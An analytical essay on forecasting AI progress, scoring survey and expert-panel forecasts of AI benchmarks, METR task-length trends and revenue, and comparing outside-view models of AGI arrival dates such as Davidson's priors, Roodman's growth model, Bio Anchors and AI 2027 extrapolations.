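Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked 421 people how far AI would advance by the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, most of them came through the site's newsletter and its posts on X. About 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, far earlier than the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 had predicted.

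Five questions were about benchmarks. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, which raised three of the starting scores.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Start | Start after o3 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software problems | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
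| Cybench | Cybersecurity competitions | 35% | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer use | 24.5% | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percent, the median forecasts missed by an average of 10 percentage points. A forecast of no change from the higher starting scores would have missed by an average of 30, so the forecasters' skill score against that baseline was 0.67 (1 − 10/30).

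Predicting no change is a weak baseline here, because everyone expected the scores to rise. A trend line would be a better baseline, but some of the benchmarks were too new to have one. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 24% within about a month of the benchmark's release, and a straight line through those two scores passes 100% less than four months later. More careful reasoning also produced a forecast that was too high. Epoch AI's reviewer expected in May 2025 that the score would clearly exceed 50%, and thinks even 75% would have been a reasonable forecast, partly because of simulations based on the few scores available.

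Extrapolation would probably have improved the Cybench forecasts. Some respondents who explained their low forecasts stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending past scores. Others thought AI companies would avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

Any trend in a test score has to flatten before it reaches the maximum. Forecasters can allow for this by extrapolating the odds, which are the share of problems solved divided by the share unsolved. If a score rises from 50% to 80% in a year, the odds go from 1 to 4. Another fourfold rise takes them to 16, or a score of 94%, whereas a straight line would give an impossible 110%. But flawed questions can put the real maximum below 100%. If it is 90%, the same method gives 88%.

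Forecasters didn't always take these ceilings into account. Some respondents forecast an average RE-Bench score above the highest possible, which is about 1.82. On SWE-bench Verified, all the models Epoch AI had tested could together solve only 87% of the problems, slightly less than the median forecast for the single best model. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, so the starting score and the outcome on that benchmark aren't strictly comparable.

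The forecasters did much worse on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the total reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents seem to have assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year. Doubling or tripling $6.4 billion gives $12.8 billion to $19.2 billion, so their forecasts would still have been far too low with the newer starting figure.

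The no-change rule was much more accurate than the median forecast on public concern about AI. In 2024, about 0.45% of Americans named computers or technological change as the country's most important problem. The median forecast for 2025 was 2%, but the actual figure was about 0.6%.

Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On average across the five benchmarks, 81% of the ranges contained it, compared with only 58% for revenue. The benchmark ranges were much better calibrated than economists' forecasts of growth more than a year ahead.

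AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that respondents' good benchmark forecasts would "naively" put AI on track for HLMI in 2030, their median date. Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 tended to forecast faster benchmark progress than the rest, but the two groups were about equally accurate, so the results give no reason to prefer 2030 to a later date. Short-range accuracy also didn't help to choose between views of the distant future in the 2022 tournament.

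The survey's 2026 round closed on 25 January. It covers developments through the end of the year, so nobody can score it fully yet.

### How METR fits a doubling time

Task length has no maximum in principle, which makes it easier to extrapolate than a percentage score. For most of 2026, METR's suite had 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals typically made about four attempts at each task, and METR took the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR couldn't get enough valid times, so it used an expert's estimate. AI models usually attempt each task six times, and a program scores the results.

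For each AI model, METR then fits a curve:

$$\log\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right) = \alpha - \beta \log_2 t$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the human time, $\alpha$ reflects the AI model's ability and $\beta$ measures how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% task length is the value of $t$ at which the right-hand side is zero. At 80% success the odds are 4 to 1, so the 80% task length is shorter than the 50% task length by a factor of $2^{1.39/\beta}$. If $\beta$ is 0.6, a model with a 50% task length of 10 hours has an 80% task length of about 2 hours.

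A model's chance of success can vary widely among tasks near its 50% task length. GPT-5's 50% task length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

To find the doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the leading models' task lengths against their release dates and fits a straight line. If the line rises by three doublings a year, the doubling time is four months. Extending it $m$ months ahead from a task length of $L_0$, with a doubling time of $d$ months, gives

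$$L = L_0 \times 2^{m/d}$$

METR prefers this exponential trend because it fitted the data on models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. METR also considered an S-shaped curve, but saw no slowdown from which to estimate where growth would level off. The steady growth doesn't come from the way METR calculates task length, because that calculation doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

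### What the expert panel expected for the end of 2026

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gives experts, superforecasters and members of the public new questions every month. The Forecasting Research Institute repeats some questions to track how the same people's forecasts change. In mid-2025 and again in spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters forecast AI's impact on society by 2040, on a scale where 8 means an impact comparable to electricity's and 9 to agriculture's. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

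In the survey that opened on 20 April 2026, panelists forecast the longest task length at which any model would reach 80% success by the end of the year. The longest when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The table compares the panelists' median forecasts with trends extended from 1.5 hours on that date to the end of the year, 8.4 months later.

| Forecast | 80% task length at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
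| Public | 3.0 hours |
| Experts | 3.4 hours |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3.4 hours |
| Doubling every four months | 6.4 hours |

The experts' median matches the forecast from seven-month doubling, roughly the average rate since 2019. In effect, they were predicting that growth would return to its long-run rate after two faster years. Comparing their median with the seven-month trend would therefore show neither to be more accurate, since it differs only from the forecast based on the faster trend.

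On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a task length of 3 hours 6 minutes. That was already 91% of the experts' forecast for the end of December. METR measures only some models and often publishes results weeks after their release, so the new record doesn't show that AI doubled its task length in 18 days. The same gaps and delays make the record on any given day an awkward starting point for a forecast. Starting from the Mythos figure raises the end-of-year forecast from 3.4 hours to 6.7 if task length doubles every seven months, and from 6.4 hours to 12 if it doubles every four.

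### Scoring the forecasts in November

Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's measurements on 20 November. Faisal reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week. If that means 40 hours at 50% success, METR's usual headline level, we can roughly test the trend from two starting points. The first is the 110 minutes that *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives for o3, which METR added in April 2025. The second is the record in mid-January 2026, when Cotra made a forecast for the year.

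| Starting date | Task length then | Forecast for 20 November 2026, seven-month doubling | Four-month doubling | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 1.8 hours | 12 hours | 51 hours | About 40 hours |
| January 2026 | 5 hours | 14 hours | 29 hours | About 40 hours |

Forecasts that assumed four-month doubling were off by a factor of 1.3 to 1.4, and those that assumed seven-month doubling by about 3. The two tests share an outcome, so together they provide little more evidence than one. It was also not obvious in April 2025 which rate to use, because Kwa and colleagues had reported that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and said only that growth might have sped up since 2024.

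The LEAP forecasts are harder to score because they concern 80% success, and the gap between task lengths at 50% and 80% success varies. In spring 2026, the best task length was about 12 hours at 50% success and 1.5 hours at 80%, a ratio of eight. If the ratio were the same in November, the 80% task length would be about 5 hours. The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours would then be too low by a factor of 1.5, and the four-month trend's 6.4 hours would be too high by a factor of 1.3.

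The trend was slightly closer than the experts, but that result depends on the ratio. If the 80% figure ended the year below about 4.7 hours, the experts would be closer. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* remarked that the 50% and 80% levels had moved together before they diverged, possibly because of noise in the newest 50% estimates.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of 26.7 hours for the frontier task length at 80% success on 1 September. If that is right, the experts' forecasts and the four-month trend were both far too low. But Naam infers the figure from an index that combines many benchmarks, and METR didn't measure it. It is also hard to reconcile with a 50% task length of only about 40 hours in November.

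Cotra's forecasts show how difficult it is to adjust a trend by judgment, even for someone with a good recent record. Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey for 2025. Compared with 40 hours, Cotra's January median of 24 hours was too low by a factor of 1.7, though 40 was at about the 80th percentile of that forecast. The March forecast of over 100 hours was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. A result above about 49 hours before the end of December could make the March forecast the closer of the two.

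In a milder case from the 2025 survey, the median FrontierMath forecast was about 30% too low before o3's release and about 10% too high afterwards. Forecasters were right to respond to o3, but they raised their forecasts slightly too much. Long-range economic forecasters overreact to news in a similar way.

### The choice of fitting window

*My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) estimated that AI task length doubled about every 210 days over the longer record, every 185 days in 2024 and every 135 days in 2025. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) put the 2025 figure at roughly 3.5 months, or 107 days, so the estimate for that year fell by about a fifth as more models came out. At a 210-day doubling time, task length would grow 3.3-fold over the next year, compared with 10.6-fold at 107 days.

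Longer records gave better forecasts of technology costs, but for task length in 2026, forecasts based only on recent data have been more accurate. This could be luck or a structural break. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, which rewards models for successful answers and works best where a program can check them. If this method changed the rate of progress, data from 2019 to 2023 are of little use for estimating the current rate. But a forecaster who uses only the recent data also assumes, from just two or three years of evidence, that the gains from the new method will continue.

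### Noise and the statistical model

Measurements of the strongest models have been very uncertain because the suite had too few hard tasks. The interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 12-hour model spans 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of progress even at the four-month rate. When METR (2026) introduced the suite in January, it contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, only five of which had measured human times. METR warned in May that it couldn't reliably measure task lengths above 16 hours with this suite. The November update added much longer tasks, but their human times are estimates.

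Once models solve most of the tasks, estimates of task length also depend more on the analyst's choices. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its curve-fitting had lowered recent models' 50% task lengths by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. If task length doubles every four months, a 20% cut equals about six weeks of progress, so the mistake had little effect on forecast dates.

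Human completion times are a larger source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for tasks with few or no measured times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but including failed attempts raised the task lengths by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the lengths by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

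An error that affects every model equally has little effect on forecasts of METR's own future measurements, because it changes the starting point and the outcome by the same factor. It matters for predicting when AI will handle real projects of a given length. With a four-month doubling time, an error of a factor of 2.3 moves that date by nearly five months. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given harder tasks to more skilled people, which could bias the doubling time itself. This can't be tested with the public data.

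Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models with a flexible curve, which predicted success on unseen tasks better than METR's approach. On this curve, tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

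This means that a trend fitted from 2023 onwards may exaggerate how fast models improve on longer tasks. GPT-4, released that year, had a task length of about 4 minutes, so the trend starts on the easy stretch. However, Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's general ability without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, those estimates almost exactly matched METR's published task lengths. They don't dispute the exponential growth, and for the strongest models their method gave nearly the same results as METR's.

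The longest tasks in the data take about 30 hours. Beyond that, difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate, so a forecast about month-long tasks depends on a relationship that nobody has checked at that length.

### Which tasks the trend describes

The length of task that AI models can complete varies widely with the kind of work. Redwood Research estimates that on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, the 50% task length is about 20 times longer than on METR's suite. On such tasks, a model can write its own tests and correct its mistakes until it passes them. Redwood had previously expected a gap of only about four times, and it describes progress on these tasks as faster than exponential.

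Naam finds a large gap in the other direction. OpenAI and Google have published data on how their models perform on internal work. At 80% success, Naam's estimates of METR task length for the same models are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Comparing OpenAI's figure with the 26.7-hour estimate for September gives an internal task length of about 12 minutes. Naam also argues that OpenAI's internal task length grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend implies.

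In the spring, Redwood Research had put the gap for typical internal tasks at a factor of only two or three. Part of the disagreement could come from tasks that no model could have completed, an objection that Naam addresses. An 80% threshold is very sensitive to such tasks. If a quarter of the tasks at every length were impossible, even a perfect model would succeed only 75% of the time and never reach 80%.

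METR's November update also reports tests of work that depends on judgment. Models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, and were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Future rounds may show how quickly models improve at such work, but one round can't establish a trend, so for now any forecast of when AI will do it well has to rely on expert judgment.

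## Dates for AGI from expert panels and from models

AGI would have to do work that requires judgment as well as work that a program can check, so forecasters can't predict its date by extrapolating a single benchmark. They either ask experts or extrapolate something with a longer record, such as years of research, world output or computing power.

### What experts expect

For its spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

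The LEAP panelists forecast when most of them would agree that such a system exists, which could be some time after it arrives. Experts and superforecasters both gave a median 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does happen, the median year is 2050 for experts, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and 2047 for superforecasters.

Interpolating between the panel's figures puts the overall chance of AGI at 50% in about 2057, rather than in 2050. Someone who gives agreement before 2100 an 80% chance, and puts half of that before the end of 2050, gives it only a 40% chance by then.

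These dates are also hard to reconcile with the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance by 2047. That milestone includes physical tasks and requires machines to be cheaper than people, so it should come no earlier than AGI as LEAP defines it. The two surveys questioned different people, but the wording probably matters too, since a change in wording alone moved the 2023 survey's date by 17 years.

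Other forecasts are much earlier. Sarma and colleagues reported in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected AGI within one to four years. Anthropic has predicted powerful AI by early 2027, but Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the probability of that at about 6%. Different definitions explain some of the spread, but Sarma and colleagues also found that people with similar training, working in the same organisations with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

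### Counting years without success

The simplest outside-view model of AGI uses only the number of years that researchers have tried and failed to build it. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956. Each year this person learns how much effort went into AI and that AGI still doesn't exist. AGI here means programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

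Davidson starts from Laplace's rule of succession, the same rule that gave dates for solving a famous open problem earlier. After $n$ failures, the chance of success in the next year is $1/(n+2)$. Seventy years have passed since 1956, so the chance for 2027 is 1 in 72, the chance for 2028 is 1 in 73 if 2027 fails, and so on. The chance that all 24 years to the end of 2050 fail is

$$\frac{71}{72} \times \frac{72}{73} \times \cdots \times \frac{94}{95} = \frac{71}{95}$$

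or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance of AGI.

The trouble with this rule is its starting point. It implies that researchers in 1956 had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. Davidson therefore lets the forecaster choose a first-year chance of 1 in $N$. With Davidson's preferred setting for how quickly failures lower the estimate, the chance of success in the next $k$ years becomes

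$$P = \frac{k}{N + n + k - 1}$$

For $N = 300$, this gives a chance of 24/393, or about 6%, by the end of 2050. The table shows how the answer depends on the first-year chance and the year the count begins. The count could instead begin in 2000, because computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable at about that time.

| First-year chance | AGI by the end of 2050, counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
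|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 25% | 47% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 24% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% | 16% |
| 1 in 300 | 6% | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 2% |

Davidson's central choice of 1 in 300 a year draws mainly on 11 large achievements in science and engineering, which took a median of 75 years. Because a list of successes leaves out the failures, Davidson assumes only a 25% chance of success in a century. Among other reference classes, notable mathematical conjectures have had about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved each year. Inventions that transformed work and society suggest less than 1 in 130, but only if exactly two such transformations have occurred.

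Davidson calls all these arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more. The formula is fixed, but its most important input is an expert's judgment about which past projects resemble AGI.

The forecast also depends on what counts as one attempt to build AGI. Instead of years, Davidson sometimes counts each 1% increase in total research effort, or each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest model. Counting research effort would give the same forecast as counting years if AI research grew at a typical speed. But the number of AI papers grew by about 11% a year, compared with 4% for researchers in the United States generally, so attempts accumulate faster. Davidson's central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 4% counting years, 8% counting research effort and 15% counting computing power.

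The computing power used in the largest training runs has since grown much faster than in Davidson's cautious case, which assumed about a 2,200-fold increase between 2020 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites Epoch AI's estimate of 3.6-fold growth a year. At that rate, the same increase takes only six years. If that growth continues, repeating one of Davidson's calculations from the end of 2026 gives about a 10% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting years instead of growth in computing power, from the same 1 in 300 starting point, gives less than 3%.

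A reader commenting on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objects that a "first trial" at building AGI has no clear meaning or sensible probability. Davidson accepts that treating each year as an independent attempt is unrealistic, and tried a version in which researchers must complete several steps in order. That version's yearly probability of AGI was much lower at first, but came within a factor of two of the simple model's after about 50 years.

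A more serious limitation is that the framework deliberately ignores how capable AI has become. Davidson's overall estimate, an average of several versions, is a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, while the LEAP panel gives an 80% chance that there will be agreement by then that AGI exists. In 2021 Davidson thought the omission made the near-term forecasts too high, because AI was still far from AGI. Models now finish week-long software tasks and prove famous conjectures, so the omitted evidence suggests the forecasts are too low. Davidson meant the result as a starting point to be updated with further evidence, so it is a poor reason to overrule experts who have seen that evidence.

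### Extending world output

*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) extrapolates from world economic output since 10,000 BCE. The economy has tended to double faster as it has grown, probably because a larger economy can produce more new ideas. If every doubling takes a fixed fraction less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period. On the smooth curve fitted to this data, each doubling takes about two thirds as long as the last, and output becomes infinite in 2047. A version that allows for random shocks gives the same median year, with a 95% range of 16 years either side.

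Output can't become infinite, so Roodman treats the result as a sign that very fast growth is possible and that the world economy may be unstable. He considers AI the most plausible cause of an explosion, but the model contains no data on AI. Using 2047 as an AGI date therefore also relies on an expert judgment about what would cause the growth.

Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made an earlier forecast of this kind in 1960. They extrapolated the growth of world population and predicted, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026, a date that passed last month. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote. World output has also grown more slowly since 1990 than Roodman's model would predict from earlier history. To match the model's smooth curve, output would have to double between 2019 and about 2028,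 which would take growth of about 8% a year, roughly twice the rate from 2000 to 2019.

A growth forecast based on past trends depends on which period the forecaster extends. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, points out that output per person in the leading economies has grown steadily for 150 years, even though growth in world output has accelerated over 10,000 years. Extending the shorter record gives continued steady growth, while extending the longer one gives explosive growth.

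Economic theory offers a way to reconcile the two records. In *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, Davidson explains that when new ideas become harder to find, steady growth requires a growing number of people to find them. Growth accelerates if extra output also leads to extra people, as it did for most of history. Extra output no longer has this effect in rich countries, but AI would restore the link if companies could turn extra output into more AI systems that do research.

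### Extending computing power

Cotra's 2020 model, known as Bio Anchors, was the leading AI timelines forecast of the early 2020s. It predicted the arrival of transformative AI, which Coefficient Giving describes as AI that makes world output grow by 20% to 30% a year. Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, using a weighted average of guesses that mostly came from biology, such as the computing power of the human brain. She then projected how quickly the computation available for training would grow, counting better algorithms as extra computation. The median date at which the available computation would reach the required amount was about 2053.

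Effective computing power has grown much faster than Cotra assumed. According to Astral Codex Ten, her assumptions implied growth of about 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's figures imply 10.7-fold. If training AGI took a trillion times the effective computing power available in 2020, reaching that level would take about 22 years at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster one.

Most of the error came from underestimating algorithmic progress. Cotra's main data were on image classifiers, for which the computation needed to reach a given score had halved every 16 months, a 1.7-fold improvement each year. Cotra judged that progress towards transformative AI would be slower and assumed about 1.3-fold, but the actual rate was about 3-fold. The unadjusted image-classifier trend would also have been too low, but closer. Expert judgment therefore made the extrapolation worse in this case, although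 Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the least researched part of the model.

By 2022 Cotra had brought the median forward to 2040. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten's review notes that Cotra listed about five changes that shortened the forecast, none of them simply faster algorithmic progress. The commenter suspects that a model with so many adjustable inputs can drift towards whatever date seems respectable, but admits having no proof that this happened.

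In 2023, Davidson published a version of Cotra's model in which AI speeds up its own development, with a median AGI date of 2043. Using Epoch AI's growth figures in that version gives 2030. This correction doesn't change the estimate of how much computation AGI needs, which nobody can check until AGI arrives. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that this estimate was the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. Astral Codex Ten replies, in effect, that the highest and lowest guesses cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. That makes the forecast less sensitive to how the guesses are weighted, but the remaining guess could still be wrong.

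### Extending task length and coding speed

Newer models forecast an earlier milestone, the automation of programming inside AI companies. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates when a superhuman coder will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, much faster and more cheaply. It accompanied *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario of how AI might develop.

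One of their methods extrapolates METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete. It starts from 15 minutes at 80% success in March 2025, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months. Each forecaster then estimated the task length a superhuman coder would need to reach. Lifland's median was ten years of human work and Jurkovic's was six weeks. They also had to decide whether each doubling would take as long as the last, 10% less time or 10% more. The table gives the dates implied by these choices, before the further adjustments in their simulation.

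| Task length needed | Each doubling 10% slower | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | March 2031 | December 2028 | August 2027 |
| Ten years | March 2039 | April 2031 | April 2028 |

Lifland gave the faster and constant cases a 45% probability each, while Jurkovic gave the faster case 40% and the constant case 50%. In the faster case, task length reaches infinity after 45 months, in December 2028, much as output does in Roodman's model, so no required task length can push the date past the end of 2028. The assumed shape of the curve, which only a few data points supported, therefore matters more than METR's measurements.

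With all the adjustments included, both forecasters' simulations had a median of 2027. Lifland's own forecast was later, at 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model. Corrections in May 2025 moved the model's median to 2029, and in December the forecasters added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. The scenario's dates also began as expert judgment. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they were similar to the median Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, held when the team started writing.

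The AI Futures Project now forecasts when AI will reach Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median from late 2029 to mid-2028. For the next update, the project added extrapolations of AI company revenue and coding uplift to its method based on task length. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI than without it.

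The uplift method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's inputs were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus 1 has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

That date depends heavily on the current uplift, which is uncertain. A METR study estimated it at between 1.04 and 1.2, probably an underestimate, while Anthropic's employees estimated their own at 4 in April 2026. With the other inputs unchanged, the wait is 13 months if current uplift is 4 and 44 months if it is 1.04. Kokotajlo's doubling time is also partly a compromise with colleagues who believed uplift was growing more slowly than the employee surveys suggested.

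The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for more confidence. But the same people chose the inputs for all three, and the project acknowledges that they may have unconsciously favoured their existing views. The project separately estimated that AI had advanced at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. Since the scenario's dates were close to Kokotajlo's original median, this method mostly rescales an expert's forecast.

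All of these dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. An Automated Coder is also not AGI. In April 2025, Lifland expected AGI about a year after a superhuman coder, and his estimate of that gap was another judgment.

### Why "use the outside view" doesn't give a date

The models' dates in the table are for different events, but that can't explain why AGI is unlikely this century under one model and explosive growth is almost certain under another.

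| Record extended | Result | Main inputs that come from judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Years without AGI | 6% chance of AGI by 2050 | First-year chance, unit of effort |
| World output | Explosive growth, median 2047 | Period covered, role of AI |
| Computing power | Transformative AI, median about 2053, later 2040 | Computation needed, progress in algorithms |
| Task length | Superhuman coder, median 2027 | Length needed, shape of the curve |
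| Coding uplift | Automated Coder in about 21 months | Current uplift, uplift needed |

AGI poses a reference-class problem because it belongs to many classes at once, including ambitious research projects, economic revolutions, products of growing computing power, and points on a software trend. Each class has its own base rate or trend, and the data don't determine which class is the right one.

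The classic case for the outside view comes from an example where choosing it was easy. In 1993, Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo described a team, including Kahneman, that had expected to finish a school curriculum in 18 to 30 months. One member then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the others had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team took eight years. Its members had taken what Kahneman and Lovallo call the inside view, planning from the details of their own project and ignoring a record that one of them already knew.

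The economist Robin Hanson applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Hanson argued that forecasters should use ideas that have worked in many past cases, and distrust theories made for an event nobody has seen. This is a sensible protection against persuasive stories, but the curriculum team could consult finished projects, and there are no finished AGI projects.

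Kokotajlo objected in 2021 that people had stretched "outside view" to cover reference classes, trend extrapolation, deference to experts and a general suspicion of strange claims. Evidence that one of these methods works then seems to support the others. Kokotajlo advised people to drop the term and name the method they mean. Roodman and Davidson also use the term for different methods. Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, calls the output model an outside view and contrasts it with the inside view that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. Davidson uses the term for the count of failed years.

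One reply is that forecasters can use several reference classes and weight them by relevance, as Davidson does. But the weights come from intuition, so the result still depends on the expert judgment that the outside view was meant to check. A better reply is that an outside-view model can be useful without supplying the final date. Roodman takes the conflict with the inside view to show that steady growth is harder to explain in theory than accelerating growth. Someone confident in steady growth then has to explain why the older pattern of acceleration has ended, and someone who predicts an explosion has to explain why growth has been slow since 1990.

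### The arguments for early and late dates

People who expect AGI soon often argue that AI will speed up its own development. Adding this feedback moved the computing-power model's forecast from 2053 to 2043, before anyone corrected its growth rates. The AI Futures Project also cites preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. Those tests used tasks with verifiable answers.

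The main argument for later dates is that success on verifiable tasks may not carry over to other work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) made this case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointing out that AI companies were paying to train models in particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. Patel thought this would make little sense if a system that learned as people do were close. In June 2025 Patel had called continual learning, the ability to keep improving on the job, "a huge bottleneck". The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy said on Patel's podcast in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away.

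In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (13 November 2026), Patel now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, at least most of a decade away. A major reason for the change was the speed of progress in mathematics.

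Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, still expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate Patel published two weeks later, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself rapidly enough to surpass every human expert before 2029. His median for full automation was 2040. Full automation requires more than matching experts, so the two forecasts differ less than their dates suggest.

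Progress in mathematics doesn't settle Patel's earlier worry, because a program can check a proof. If AI research is like mathematics, AI could speed up its own development while still being poor at other kinds of work. But AI research may be more like designing evaluations, and models did badly at that in METR's November tests. Parts of AI research are easy to score, such as whether a change makes training cheaper. Choosing what to study may be harder to score, and experiments take time and computing power however good the ideas are.

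Expert opinion has swung more than the underlying trends. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes excitement in early 2025, scepticism later that year and a return to short timelines in early 2026, although AI became steadily more useful throughout. According to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, Lifland's median for AGI moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2035 that November, largely because of corrections and changes to the forecasting models. In the first quarter of 2026, Lifland's date for the Automated Coder moved about a year and a half earlier.

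Long-range economic forecasts change too much in response to news, and AI forecasts may too, which would be a reason to move them only part of the way towards each new date. But in 2022 Cotra moved her median from the 2050s to 2040. If AGI arrives around 2030, that revision was too small, and a partial one would have been even further off.

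## How to set the weight

A forecaster can take a weighted average of the experts' forecast and the outside-view model's instead of choosing between them. The right weights depend on how large each one's errors tend to be, and the evidence on that is uneven.

| Case | Horizon | Outside-view model | More accurate | Did the experts' edge change with the horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inflation | Current to fifth quarter | Median of the last 20 rates; latest value | Experts in the current quarter, then a tie with the median; experts against the latest value | Gone by the second quarter against the median; roughly halved against the latest value |
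| Growth and inflation in 89 countries | Up to 10 years | None scored | Unknown | Unknown, though experts overreacted more at long range |
| US productivity | 10 years | Average since 1947 | The average, in 1997 and 2004 | Only one horizon |
| World politics | 5 to 25 years | Base rate, known in hindsight | Specialists, except on nuclear weapons at 5 years | Still large at 25 years for nuclear weapons, mostly gone for borders |
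| Technology costs | Up to 10 years | Continued cost trends | The trends | Not reported |
| AI researchers' milestones | 6.5 years | No change; same chance for every milestone | Researchers against no change; a tie with the constant chance | Only one horizon |
| 2022 tournament | Under 3 years | No change; continued trend | The rules against individuals; roughly a tie with the median forecast | Only one horizon |
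| AI benchmarks and task length | A year or less | No change; four-month doubling | Forecasters against no change; the trend, slightly, on task length | Too short to tell |
| AGI | Decades | Several, which disagree | Unknown | Unknown |

Experts tended to beat a no-change forecast when the quantity was changing, but they rarely beat a rule that suited the series. The main exception is nuclear weapons, where the rule was crude.

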